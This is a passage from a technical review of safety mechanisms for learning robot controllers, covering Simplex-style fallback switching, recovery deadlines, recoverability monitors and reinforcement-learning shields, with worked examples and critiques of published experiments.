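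According to the published numbers, a learner could do this. Suppose the cart is crossing the middle of the track at 0.95 metres per second, with the pole upright but toppling backwards at 2.2 radians per second. The measure is just under 0.6, so the coordinator does nothing. If the learner now applies no force, the measure will be about 1.05 by the next check, which is outside the envelope. This estimate uses Cao and colleagues' linear model of the cart-pole, which leaves out friction. None of the plotted runs, which used a pre-trained learner, shows such a jump. But to make safety fully independent of the learner, engineers would have to limit its commands, check more often or test each command before sending it.

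### The cart-pole and the walking robot

Cao and colleagues ran the cart-pole test in simulation. They pre-trained the learner with random pushes and a range of friction levels, then set the friction outside that range. They compared the pre-trained policy with no further learning, the same policy with continued learning but no teacher, and the SeC-Learning Machine. To test the learner while it still performed poorly, they examined it after two, three, four and five episodes of up to 1,500 steps each. In the plotted runs, the SeC-Learning Machine never left the safety envelope, while both alternatives did. The learner's reward also rose faster and more steadily with the teacher than without it.

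This is a fair test of the main claim, because the learner had barely started adapting to the new friction. It also tests the teacher a little, because the teacher's equations for the cart-pole have no friction term, so its model was wrong too. The paper does not report how large the error was or how close it came to the bound.

The second test used a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. In the simulator, the learner had practised walking at 0.6 metres per second. The real robot had to walk at 0.35 metres per second, keep its body within 12 centimetres of the intended height and turn no more than 0.2 radians (11 degrees) from its heading. Learning lasted 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, or five minutes in all.

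The pre-trained policy broke the safety limits on the real floor, and so did a policy that had learned there for 20 episodes without a teacher. With the teacher, the robot stayed within the limits in episodes 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20. It also walked safely in episode 20 when the teacher was switched off.

The evidence is plotted runs and videos, with no count of takeovers or repeated trials. The final demonstration shows that the learner could walk safely on that floor at that speed, but not that it would be safe without the teacher on another floor or after another month of learning.

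### Real-DRL's criticism of earlier backups

Real-DRL keeps the learner, the teacher and the switch, but its learner can start from scratch. The teacher takes over when any safety-related quantity reaches an inner boundary, which is set at a fraction of that quantity's limit. For example, one simulated robot had a forward-tilt limit of 1 radian (57 degrees) and a fraction of 0.6, so the teacher would take over at 34 degrees. The teacher keeps control until the robot is back inside the inner boundary. The gap between the inner boundary and the limit allows for delays in computing, communication and the motors.

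Mao and colleagues object that earlier designs assume the fallback controller is safe. Its safety depends on a physical model, which may be badly wrong in an unforeseen environment, such as freezing rain. Their criticism covers several designs, including the Neural Simplex Architecture, which pairs a neural network with a verified controller, and the group's own *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025). They propose computing the patch in real time, using the latest sensor readings to update the fallback controller's model each time it takes over.

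The criticism is sound, but the remedy addresses only part of it. In the equations for the walking robot, the update changes only the body's roll, pitch and yaw, so the new model is more accurate for a robot tilting on a pile of stones. But the equations contain no term for friction, so a robot standing level on ice gets the same model as one standing level on dry concrete. The effect of the ice is therefore part of the error h, and the proof again assumes that h stays within its bound.

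Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this bound may fail in places such as disaster areas and snow squalls, so they add a second mechanism. At each step, the teacher estimates the error by comparing the robot's measured state with the model's prediction. If the estimate exceeds the bound, the teacher adds a correction to its command that is meant to cancel the error.

This works if the next error resembles the last one and the motors can counteract it. When a foot first touches ice, the last error is a poor predictor of the next. Once the foot is on the ice, pushing harder may only make it slip further. The theorem guarantees that the teacher's ordinary commands stay within the motors' limits, but it does not cover the added correction, and there is no proof that the correction brings the error back within its bound.

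The published settings for the simulated walking robot also fail a condition of the theorem, which requires the takeover state to lie inside the patch. If the teacher takes over at a fraction η of the limit and aims for χ times that state, the distance to the aim point is (1 − χ)η, which must be smaller than the patch's half-width θ. Mao and colleagues give η = 0.6, χ = 0.15 and θ = 0.3, so the distance is 0.51 and the teacher would start well outside the patch in which the theorem guarantees safety. The settings may be misprinted, but with the published values the theorem does not cover that experiment, and the robot's good performance there is evidence from testing alone.

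The cart-pole settings meet this condition, with a distance of 0.49 and a half-width of 0.5. They also meet a second condition, which limits the model error, but κ could rise by only about 19 per cent before that condition failed.

### How Real-DRL performed

The largest comparison used a simulated wilderness with uneven ground, moving stones, trees and unexpected patches of ice. A four-legged robot had to pass a series of waypoints without falling or hitting anything. Mao and colleagues tested each method after 4,500 episodes of training. CLF-DRL and Phy-DRL have rewards that encourage safety but no fallback controller. Runtime assurance and Neural Simplex have fallback controllers with fixed models.

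| Method | Outcome | Waypoints reached | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-DRL | fell | 0 | – | – |
| Phy-DRL | collided | 1 | – | – |
| Runtime assurance | fell | 2 | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | collided | 2 | – | – |
| Teacher alone | succeeded | 4 | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
| Real-DRL | succeeded | 4 | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |

The teacher completed the course without any learner. Learning made the robot 18 per cent faster and cut its energy use by 19 per cent, but the robot could stay upright without it. This is how a Simplex system should work. The failures of the two older designs support the criticism of fixed models, although the table gives only one outcome for each method, which cannot show how often each would fail.

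A separate video isolates the effect of updating the model. On rough, stony ground, a teacher with a fixed model failed to keep the robot safe, while a teacher with an updated model succeeded even when the robot was suddenly kicked. Stones tilt the robot, and the update accounts for tilt, so a comparison on ice alone would be a harder test.

Mao and colleagues also returned to the real A1 robot, again with 15-second episodes. As in the 2024 study, the policies from the simulator broke the safety limits and the robot with a teacher did not. When the authors switched the teacher off in the first and twentieth episodes, the learner had become safe by the twentieth. They then subjected the robot to combinations of disturbances that it had never met in training:

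- random noise in the learner's commands, together with a payload of about 4 pounds dropped on the robot's back
- the same kind of noise, together with a kick and a real fault that interrupted the robot's computing or communication
- the same kind of noise, together with a sudden push from the side

The robot stayed safe in all three. The noise affects only the learner, so it tests whether the teacher can cope with bad commands. The payload, the kick and the push also disturb the teacher, and the computing fault tests the allowance for delay. The trials are useful, but the authors did not report how large the model error became. The error may have stayed within its bound throughout, or it may have exceeded the bound, in which case the correction may have kept the robot safe.

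Neither study deliberately made the error bound false to see what would happen. This is the most important missing test, because it would show whether the robot fails gradually or suddenly when its main assumption is false. The studies also didn't test a faulty sensor or motor wear over months of use.

### What the learner takes from the teacher

Real-DRL stores the teacher's examples in a separate buffer, and the proportion of each training batch that comes from it rises with danger. If V(s) is the measure of danger, the proportion is

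ρ₁V(s) + ρ₂,

up to a maximum of 1. With ρ₁ = 1, ρ₂ = 0 and a batch of five, a state with V = 0.5 gives three examples from the teacher and two from the learner's own experience. The purpose is to make up for the rarity of dangerous moments, which a learner that samples at random would seldom see.

Mao and colleagues tested the new sampling method on a simulated cart-pole in which unusual conditions made up only 10 per cent of the training. They then switched off the teacher and tested the learner in those conditions from five random starting states. The learner trained with the new method stayed safe much more reliably than one trained with a single buffer. The size of this effect may not carry over to the walking robot. In the cart-pole test, the teacher's examples fill the whole batch once V reaches 0.09, whereas in the simulated wilderness they make up only about 5 to 6 per cent of it.

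In another test, removing all the teacher's examples made learning slower and less stable. A third test measured how much of each episode the teacher controlled. By the fifth episode, the learner could keep the cart-pole within its limits without the teacher's help, and after the fiftieth the teacher rarely took over.

Switching can also interfere with learning. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, point out that when a fallback controller overrides the learner, many different bad commands lead to the same result. The learner then gets little information about which of them was worse. Their system, AutoSafe, blends the two commands:

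(1 − λ) × learner's command + λ × safe command.

The weight λ on the backup controller's command rises from 0 to 1 as danger increases. At λ = 0.5, the robot carries out a command halfway between the learner's and the backup controller's, and the variance of the learner's random exploration falls to a quarter of its value at λ = 0. The learner still gets feedback on how its own command affected the outcome, which should help it improve.

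The drawback is that λ depends partly on the average and spread of the learner's own commands. The calculation also aims only to keep the probability of an unsafe command below a chosen level, not to rule such commands out. AutoSafe can keep a hard switch for commands that fail a safety check. Without that switch, its safety would depend partly on an accurate description of the learner's behaviour, which changes as it learns.

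*Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) describes a design that better separates the learner from its teacher, the non-learning backup controller. Everything runs on the robot, because a wireless link to a remote computer adds delay and may fail in a forest. The learner uses the graphics processor and issues 20 commands a second, while the backup uses the main processor and issues 200, so a heavy burst of training is less likely to slow the backup down. But the published rule switches to the backup only after the robot has left the safety set, so the set must be drawn more tightly than the real limits to leave any margin for delay.

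### Rechecking the whole system after a change

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) survey robots that update themselves in *Who Improves the Robot?* They recommend that after any change to the policy, the monitor or the backup, engineers check all three together for detection errors and delays, and check whether recovery is still possible. The check should also cover the software that processes sensor data and the interface to the motors. They present these checks as their own synthesis of the research, and few of the studies they cover track safety over repeated updates.

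Their advice to recheck when the learner changes makes sense even though the teacher's guarantee does not depend on the learner, because the learner decides where the robot goes. Like the car that took a shortcut over gravel, a robot with a new gait or route may need rescuing at speeds and on surfaces where nobody has checked the theorem's bound on model error.

The work involved in a recheck depends on what has changed. After an update to the learner, engineers can keep the proof and check the model's errors in the states the robot has started visiting since the update. Real-DRL's teacher can already estimate these errors. If engineers raise the trigger level, they must also confirm that the patch still fits inside the envelope. If they change the teacher or the software that estimates the robot's state, they must recheck the whole argument.

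Zhou and colleagues also warn that frequent corrections can hide an unsafe policy. A robot that never falls may have a good learner, or a bad one that its teacher often corrects. They therefore want logs to record both the command the learner proposed and the one the robot carried out. They add that raising an alarm threshold merely to reduce interventions can hide a decline in safety.

The share of time the teacher is in control is a useful warning sign. If it rises, either the learner or the environment has probably changed. The model's prediction errors can help distinguish the two, because the model predicts the next state from the command the robot carried out, whether the learner or the teacher issued it. If takeovers become more common while the prediction errors stay the same, the learner is more likely to be the cause, and restoring an earlier version of it may help. If the errors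 grow too, the floor or the robot may have changed, although a learner that has started reaching unfamiliar states would produce the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues note that restoring an earlier policy cannot undo a mechanical fault or a change in friction.

They also caution against treating safety in one round of learning as safety for life. If δₖ is an upper limit on the chance of a violation in round k, the chance of at least one violation in K rounds is no more than

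δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K.

If the risk limit is 0.1 per cent per round, 200 rounds allow a total risk of up to 20 per cent. The proofs for the SeC-Learning Machine and Real-DRL instead rule out violations entirely, as long as their assumptions hold. But engineers can rarely be certain that a bound on model error holds on every surface the robot will cross. The longer the robot keeps learning and exploring, the more chances that bound has to fail.

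## When to take control from a controller that is still adapting

In the robots of the previous section, the teacher takes over whenever the danger measure reaches a threshold, whatever the learner is doing. This rule causes trouble when a controller has to leave its normal range to adapt. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) describes such a case in a simulated spacecraft, whose learned controller has to cope with actuator faults.

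Suppose a fault reverses one actuator, so that a command to turn left turns the craft right. A controller designed for a working actuator will respond by commanding a harder left turn, which increases the error. An adapting controller can learn the reversal, but only by issuing commands and measuring the response while the craft swings further off its heading. A monitor that trips at the first breach of the heading limit may stop a controller that was about to recover. If the monitor latches, staying in a safe holding mode once tripped, the controller cannot resume control.

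Shojaei's controller recovered from 97.8 per cent of reversed-actuator faults and from 94.4 per cent of faults that changed an actuator's strength within the range it had trained on. A conventional controller that did not account for faults recovered from none, and the best classical adaptive controller recovered from 55 per cent of the strength faults. A monitor that always stopped the learned controller early would prevent most of its recoveries.

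### A deadline for recovery

Shojaei's remedy is to give the controller a deadline. The fallback takes over only if the controller has not recovered by then.

The deadline comes from split conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past measurements into a limit with a known error rate. Engineers run the controller through n faults that they did not use in training, time each recovery and sort the times from shortest to longest. If α is the share of recoveries they are willing to interrupt, the deadline is the k-th shortest time, where

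k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 calibration runs and 95 per cent coverage, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the deadline is the 95th shortest time.

This works for any distribution of recovery times. If the next recovery is the same kind of event as the previous 99, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100, and it finishes by the deadline in 95 of those places. The 95 per cent is an average over all the sets of runs the engineers might have collected, and the true figure for any one set of 99 is usually between about 91 and 98 per cent.

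The guarantee limits how often the monitor interrupts a controller that would have recovered, but not how much damage a failing controller can do before the deadline. The system therefore also needs a hard limit, so that the fallback takes over at once if the craft comes close to the edge of the recoverable region, however much time remains. A deadline is useful only if the system can safely wait. On the X-15-3, the final oscillation lasted 17 seconds before the aircraft began to break up, which would have left little time to wait.

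Shojaei reports that with the deadline in place, the controller remained 94.5 per cent autonomous and the monitor still caught the cases in which the controller failed to recover.

### What further learning does to the deadline

The calculation assumes that the next recovery will resemble the calibration runs. This may be false if the controller has learned since those runs, because an earlier version of it produced them.

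For example, suppose the deadline is 60 seconds and 80 of the 99 calibration runs took 48 seconds or less. The controller then learns to probe for faults more gently, which is easier on the hardware but makes every recovery take 25 per cent longer. A recovery that used to take 48 seconds now takes 60, so only about 80 per cent of recoveries meet the deadline. The monitor now interrupts about one good recovery in five instead of one in twenty, even though the controller is no less safe and the monitor is working as designed. If learning instead made recoveries much faster, the old deadline would interrupt almost none of them but would leave a failing controller in charge for longer than necessary.

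Shojaei's controller mostly avoids this problem by using Rapid Motor Adaptation, in which engineers train a network beforehand to infer hidden conditions from a machine's recent motion. During a fault, the network's estimate of the fault changes but its weights do not, so the same program that the engineers timed will handle the next fault. The deadline accounts for adaptation within a recovery, but not for learning that carries over from one recovery to the next.

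A change in the environment can break the assumption too. On faults outside the original training range, a retrained version of Shojaei's controller scored only 57 to 67 per cent, and four times as much training data from inside the range made it worse. If interruptions become more common, engineers can run the old and new versions of the controller on the same simulated faults. If only the new version is slow, the learning caused the slowdown, but if both are slow on the faults now occurring, the faults have changed.

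Engineers could recalibrate the deadline by collecting 99 new runs after each update. This is easy in a simulator but harder on a real spacecraft, where some of the necessary data is also missing because the fallback interrupts slow recoveries. If it takes over at 60 seconds, nobody finds out whether the controller would have recovered at 70. Engineers who used only the completed recoveries would set the next deadline too short, and would shorten it again each time they recalibrated.

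*Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a method that adjusts its permitted error rate while the system runs. It lowers that rate after an error, and lowers it more if the error coincided with a serious safety violation. This bounds the long-run frequency of violations and their average severity. But a spacecraft may have only a few serious faults in its life, and a bound on the long-run average offers little protection against the next one.

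Calibration can also fail when engineers use its results to redesign the controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) considers conformal limits on the error of a learned model of the plant. It reports that building these limits into a controller does not preserve its safety guarantee, and proposes updating the controller in repeated rounds. Such a guarantee can fail, for example, when the redesigned controller takes the system into states that were rare in the calibration data.

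### Retraining after a takeover

In the original Simplex design, a controller that issued an unsafe command stayed off until a person switched it back on. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, instead retrain the controller after a takeover and then hand control back to it.

While the fallback controls the plant, the learner runs in shadow mode. At each step it proposes a command, which is not sent to the motors, and a simulation predicts where that command would have taken the plant one step later. If the plant would have left the recoverable region, the learner receives a large penalty (−20,000 in the rover test below). Otherwise it receives the ordinary reward for performance. The learner can therefore find out that a command is dangerous without carrying it out.

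The learner never trains on the fallback's commands, unlike the learners in the previous section, which train partly on their teacher's. Phan and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated pendulum. They trained some controllers by replacing each unrecoverable command with the fallback's, both at the motor and in the training data, and others by penalising the bad command and ending the run safely. After a million steps, the controllers trained with replacements still issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties never issued one. This is probably because the first group's training data never included a bad command followed by a bad result. The finding doesn't rule out learning from a teacher, since Real-DRL's learner also trains on its own experience.

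### Handing control back

The robots in the previous section avoid rapid switching by keeping the teacher in control for a minimum time. Phan and colleagues offer two other rules.

One is to simulate the current learner for T steps from the present state, and to hand control back only if no takeover would occur in that time. They use T = 10 for the pendulum and for an artificial pancreas. The other rule requires a safe distance from the point at which a takeover would occur. Their rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, and its fallback brakes at 1.6 m/s² and then picks a new direction. At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres:

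0.2 (clearance) + 0.2 (braking) + 0.01 (sensor gaps) = 0.41 m.

The learner gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover can cover in five steps at top speed.

The distance rule is based on the worst the learner could do, so it remains valid after any update. The simulation rule depends on how the learner behaves. However, Phan and colleagues update the learner only while the fallback is in control, so the version that gets control is the one they have just simulated, and it stays fixed until the next takeover. If the learner could also update while in control, the simulation might be out of date within a few steps. That would cause extra takeovers rather than accidents, because the monitor would still check every command.

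### The rover and the artificial pancreas

Phan and colleagues ran the simulated rover 10,000 times through a field of 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 runs and was in control for 70,974 steps, each of which gave the learner one update. They then tested the learner without the fallback from 1,000 starting points, ending a run if the learner issued an unrecoverable command.

| Version of the learner | Unrecoverable command | Ran out of time | Reached target |
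|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| After 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| After 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| After 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| After 71,000 more updates of ordinary training | 108 | 224 | 668 |
| After 3 million more updates of ordinary training | 78 | 43 | 879 |

Retraining worked much better than continuing the original training, which at first made the rover worse. Phan and colleagues think this is because retraining concentrates on states near the takeover boundary, while the original training starts each run from a random place. After 20,000 updates, the rover issued fewer unrecoverable commands than before, but it ran out of time more often and its average reward was lower.

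Neither hand-back rule checks for such losses. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (2026) describes a stricter test. A controller may add a new recovery skill only if the combined controller can perform that recovery and exactly replay every protected successful run. In experiments on two systems, the controllers kept every success of the original version. The test saved only eight protected conditions, however, and blocked 33 recoveries that the controllers could otherwise have gained.

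The artificial pancreas gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and should keep blood glucose between 4 and 11 mmol/L. Its fallback can only turn the pump off and cannot remove insulin already delivered, so a state is recoverable only if glucose would stay above 4 with the pump turned off immediately. The monitor must therefore act while glucose is still normal.

Phan and colleagues deliberately gave this controller too little initial training. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the following 9,600. Tested without the fallback, the original controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none. The reported total of 61 updates is puzzling, because updating the controller once per step under the fallback should have produced at least 250.

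In both tests, the monitor used the same equations that governed the simulated plant. A real patient's response to insulin varies with exercise and illness, and a monitor with the wrong equations might turn the pump off too late. Retraining could make this worse, because the learner would use the same wrong equations to learn which doses were safe. Phan and colleagues leave the problem of model errors to future work. Their definition of recoverable also covers only low glucose, and turning the pump off does not help a patient whose glucose is too high.

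### The last moment at which recovery works

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured recoverability by experiment, because nobody can write down equations of motion for every task a household robot might attempt. They used two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the model every 8 or 10 steps of each simulated run. They later restored each saved state several times, let the robot try an available action and counted how often it finished the task.

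If V(t) is the chance of success with the best available action at step t, the last recoverable moment is

H = the latest t at which V(t) ≥ 0.5.

When to take control depends on which actions are available. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared letting the robot continue with a short script in which it froze, opened its gripper if necessary, drew back and then resumed the task. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, failed 66 times on the harder set of tasks. In 14 of these failures, there was a point at which continuing gave an even chance of success. With the script, there was such a point in 33. In the 13 failures that both actions could recover, the script moved the last such point later by a median of 40 steps, in runs of at most 220 steps.

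A recovery action can also do harm. For the other model, the script left recoverable failures at 25 out of 55 but moved the median last moment earlier, from step 90 to step 70. In one test of OpenVLA-OFT with noise added to its movements, the script reduced recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87. The script's chance of success also does not always fall steadily. In 8 of 20 failures examined more closely, it fell and then rose again.

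In failures that were recoverable at some point, every monitor tested raised more than half of its alarms after the last moment when continuing could still have worked. Alarms raised at random times were also late in about 73 per cent of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures. Much of the lateness arises because the chance to recover ends early, at a median of step 44 for OpenVLA-OFT on the harder tasks.

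An early alarm is useful only if false alarms are rare enough. Let p be the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures that the monitor catches, s the average saving from stopping a failure early and w the average cost of a false alarm. Stopping and resetting the robot pays off only if the false-alarm rate on successful runs is below

f* = pds / ((1 − p)w).

For a monitor that watched whether the arm was still moving, p was 0.137 and d was 0.879. If we count one reset as equal to ten typical successful runs, s was about 0.09 resets and w about 1.24. The break-even false-alarm rate, f*, is then 1 per cent. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25 per cent, so the robot would have done better without it. Even with perfect detection, the break-even rate would be only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent. By that standard, a recovery deadline that interrupts 5 per cent of good recoveries could also do more harm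 than good, if each interruption means starting again.

The two models did not learn during these tests, so *RESCUE* cannot show how learning moves the last recoverable moment or how quickly a monitor goes out of date. It does show that a monitor's calibration can fail without any learning. One type of monitor, set to give false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs, gave them in 26.5 per cent on new tasks. Rolling back the models would not have helped, because they had not changed.

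The method would also work for a learner, since engineers could repeat it after each update. They would need to repeat it both for running the script and for letting the model continue, because the script ends by handing the task back to the model. If the learner became worse at picking up dropped blocks, this fallback would become worse too. All the failures in the study came from running out of time in a simulator. When a robot is about to break a glass, there is a last moment at which the failure can be prevented, and extending the time limit cannot change it.

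### A monitor trained on the fallback

Changes in the learner affect a monitor less if it predicts only what the fallback can do. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, built such a monitor for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The fallback is a fixed balancing policy designed to bring the robot to a standstill. From the robot's posture and movement, the monitor predicts whether the policy could do this within three seconds. It also estimates its own uncertainty, and triggers the fallback if it predicts a poor outcome or the uncertainty is high.

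The monitor needed training examples close to the limit of what the robot could recover from, but running the balancing policy from ordinary starting positions rarely produces them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a second program to push the simulated robot into unfamiliar states that might still be recoverable. With this training, the monitor recognised 87.1 per cent of recoverable states after the hardest pushes in one test set, up from 42.5 per cent.

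They then tested the monitor in simulation with two walking policies. One was healthy, and the other had severe sensor noise and blackouts to imitate a policy still under development. Under the hardest pushes, the monitor reduced falls from 12.2 to 8.9 per cent for the healthy walker and from 47.8 to 20.8 per cent for the degraded one. The same monitor helped both because it assesses the balancing policy rather than the walking policy, which makes the result useful for continual learning.

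In trials without pushes, the degraded walker fell 10.6 per cent of the time even with the monitor, while the healthy walker never fell. Feng and colleagues attribute these falls mainly to randomness in the simulation. But the healthy walker faced the same randomness, so the degraded one must have added to the risk, perhaps by putting the robot in states that were harder to rescue.

The degraded walker also triggered the monitor in 93 per cent of the trials without pushes, although it would have fallen in only 35 per cent of them without intervention. In more than half of the trials, the fallback interrupted a walk that would probably have stayed upright. A learner in that condition would get little practice at recovering by itself, the same problem the spacecraft controller had.

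With the hardest pushes, the monitor confidently predicted a fall an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. That may be long enough to soften a fall, but it is far too short for a learner to experiment. The monitor's outputs are also uncalibrated. The program that searched for training examples modified a normal walk, so a learner that developed a very different gait might take the robot into states missing from the monitor's training data. Ideally the monitor would then output high uncertainty and trigger the fallback more often, but nobody has tested it on a gait that changes through learning.

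### Certifying the way back

The usual way to certify a robot is to prove that its controller keeps it within a fixed safe set. The proof needs a reliable model of how the robot behaves under that controller, so each update to a controller that is still learning can invalidate the proof. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers should instead certify that a trusted recovery controller can take over. The controller in normal use can then be learned or experimental.

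Their recovery controller follows a reference path that engineers have checked beforehand. Around the path is a tube, which contains the states from which the controller will bring the robot back. If L is the distance from the path, measured in a way that takes account of speed as well as position, the controller shrinks it at a rate γ:

L(t) ≤ L(0)e^(−γt).

In the drone test γ was 0.14 per second, so the distance halves about every five seconds. The drone stays in the tube as long as disturbances push it outwards at a speed of no more than γr, where r is the tube's radius.

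Like the recoverable region, the tube does not depend on the learner, but the robot must stay inside it until the switch. The certificate also gives the rate of recovery, which could help engineers judge how long they can wait before switching.

Berrueta and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated drone flying past an obstacle of uncertain size. The drone's normal controller followed a fixed plan and did not learn. Their method, which switches once between the normal and recovery controllers, succeeded in all 20 trials. A method that continually blends the two controllers' commands also succeeded every time, but the drone took an average of 6.7 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 5.2 seconds with a single switch. With a conventional safety filter, the drone crashed every time. That comparison was uneven, because the filter assumed an obstacle radius of 0.30 metres and the recovery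 controller allowed for 0.80, while the real radius was at least 0.66. They also used their method on a full-size racing car in the rain.

They describe the normal controller as needing no model, and add that the guarantee does not depend on predicting its path correctly, because the monitor keeps checking the measured state. However, the robot can move between checks. Let E be the measured state's distance from the path, expressed as an energy, and let E_max be its value at the edge of the tube. The normal controller may continue for another h seconds if

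E + hE′ + ½Bh² ≤ E_max,

where E′ is the rate at which E is changing and B is a limit on how sharply that rate can change under the normal controller.

Suppose E_max = 1, E = 0.8, E′ = 1 per second and the monitor checks every tenth of a second. With B = 10, the left-hand side is 0.95, so the controller may continue. If the learner has since become more abrupt and B should now be 30, the left-hand side is really 1.05, and the robot could leave the tube before the next check. The recovery controller would still be sound but might take over too late. As with the SeC-Learning Machine, engineers can prevent this by limiting the learner's commands or checking more often.

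The certificate covers a single switch to the recovery controller. Returning control to the learner requires a separate condition, which engineers would have to certify for the version of the learner about to take over.

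## Shields around reinforcement learning agents

A shield blocks or replaces one unsafe action at a time, and the learner makes the next choice as usual. The fallback controllers in the last two sections take over the whole machine for a while, so engineers also need a rule for handing control back to the learner.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) how a program can build a shield from a safety rule and a model of the environment. Their method suits agents that choose from a short list of actions, such as moving north or opening a valve.

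### How a program builds a shield

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and learns to use as little energy as possible. The safety rule requires that the tank never run dry or overflow, and that the valve keep each new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The environment model can be rough. It gives ranges for the outflow (0 to 1 litre per second) and for the inflow while the valve is open (1 to 2 litres per second), but leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn.

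The program combines the rule and the model into a game between the agent and the environment. On each turn, the environment makes any move the model permits, and the agent then picks an action. The agent loses if the rule is ever violated. A strategy counts as winning only if it prevents violations whatever permitted moves the environment makes.

The winning region W is the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing forever. To find it, the program starts with every state that obeys the rule. It removes any state in which every action might lead outside the set, then checks the remaining states again, because each removal can make others unsafe. When a pass removes nothing, the remaining states are W. In state s, the shield allows the actions

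{ a : every state that a could lead to from s is in W }.

The game for the tank has 602 states, and the computation takes less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow would bring the tank to its limit of 100.

### A robot on a small grid

Suppose a robot has to travel from the top left of this grid to the goal.

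| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | floor | floor | floor | goal |
| Bottom row | floor | ice | ice | hole |

The robot can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Every move works from an ordinary floor cell or the goal, but from an icy cell the robot may slide one cell to the right whichever move it chooses. The safety rule is never to enter the hole.

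The program starts with the seven cells other than the hole. It first removes the icy cell in column 3, because a slide from there ends in the hole. It then removes the icy cell in column 2, because a slide from there ends in the cell it just removed. The next pass removes nothing, so W consists of the top row and the bottom-left cell. Within W, the shield blocks moving down from columns 2, 3 and 4 of the top row and moving right from the bottom-left cell, but it leaves the route along the top open.

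A simpler safeguard that only blocked steps into the hole would let the robot onto the ice in column 2. Two slides could then take it into the hole whatever it did.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, prove that a shield of this kind needs a list of the possible transitions but not their probabilities. The shield is therefore the same whether the robot slides once in a hundred moves or every second move. If the rule only forbids certain states, the list may also include transitions that never happen, which make the shield stricter than necessary but no less safe.

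### Why the guarantee covers any policy

The proof is an induction like the one for the Simplex switching rule. The robot starts in W, and every allowed action leads to a state in W, whatever the environment does within the model's limits. Every state in W has at least one allowed action, so the robot stays in W forever.

This argument does not depend on the robot's policy, so further learning alone cannot break the guarantee. Even if a bad update ruined the policy, the robot could not enter the hole.

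The winning region W resembles the recoverable region R of a Simplex system, but R depends on what one fallback controller can do, while W is defined over all possible sequences of actions. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) add in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that a shield interferes less than a Simplex system, because the agent may choose any safe action instead of having to accept the fallback's.

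In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. With a shield that took two seconds to compute, the car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. The method's main drawback is that somebody has to supply the model. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because blocking unsafe actions requires some way of telling which ones are unsafe.

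### What an agent fails to learn behind a shield

When a shield replaces an action the agent proposed, the designers must assign the proposed action either a punishment or the reward that the replacement earned. In the second case, a robot in column 3 of the top row might propose "down", be moved right to the goal and receive the full reward for "down", so it would have no incentive to stop proposing it. Alshiekh and colleagues say that the shield has to stay on after training in either case, because punishment does not guarantee that unsafe actions disappear from the final policy.

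Könighofer and colleagues measured what happens when the shield is removed, using a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all its apples first or by making the opponent crash. While the agent's snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates the collision risk of each choice at the next crossing. It blocks any choice whose risk exceeds a threshold, usually 1 per cent. If every choice exceeds the threshold, it allows the safest.

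The agents in the table below trained for 270,000 steps with a reward that encouraged them to cut off the other snake. Two of them also lost 100 points each time the shield blocked an action, the same penalty as for losing a game. After training, every agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
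| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield (1% threshold) and penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield (50% threshold) and penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four agents did about equally well. The differences were small enough to be chance, and no agent lost a game through a collision. Without the shield, the agent that had trained unshielded did best. It won 43 fewer games than it had with the shield on, while the agent that had trained behind a shield won 208 fewer.

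Penalties helped, but even with the stricter threshold they closed less than half of the 172-win gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty falls on an action that might cause a collision several moves later. An unshielded agent is penalised for the collision itself, which may be easier to learn from. The table covers one trained policy of each kind, so the sizes of these gaps could change in another training run. But a second agent, trained to play cautiously, showed the same pattern.

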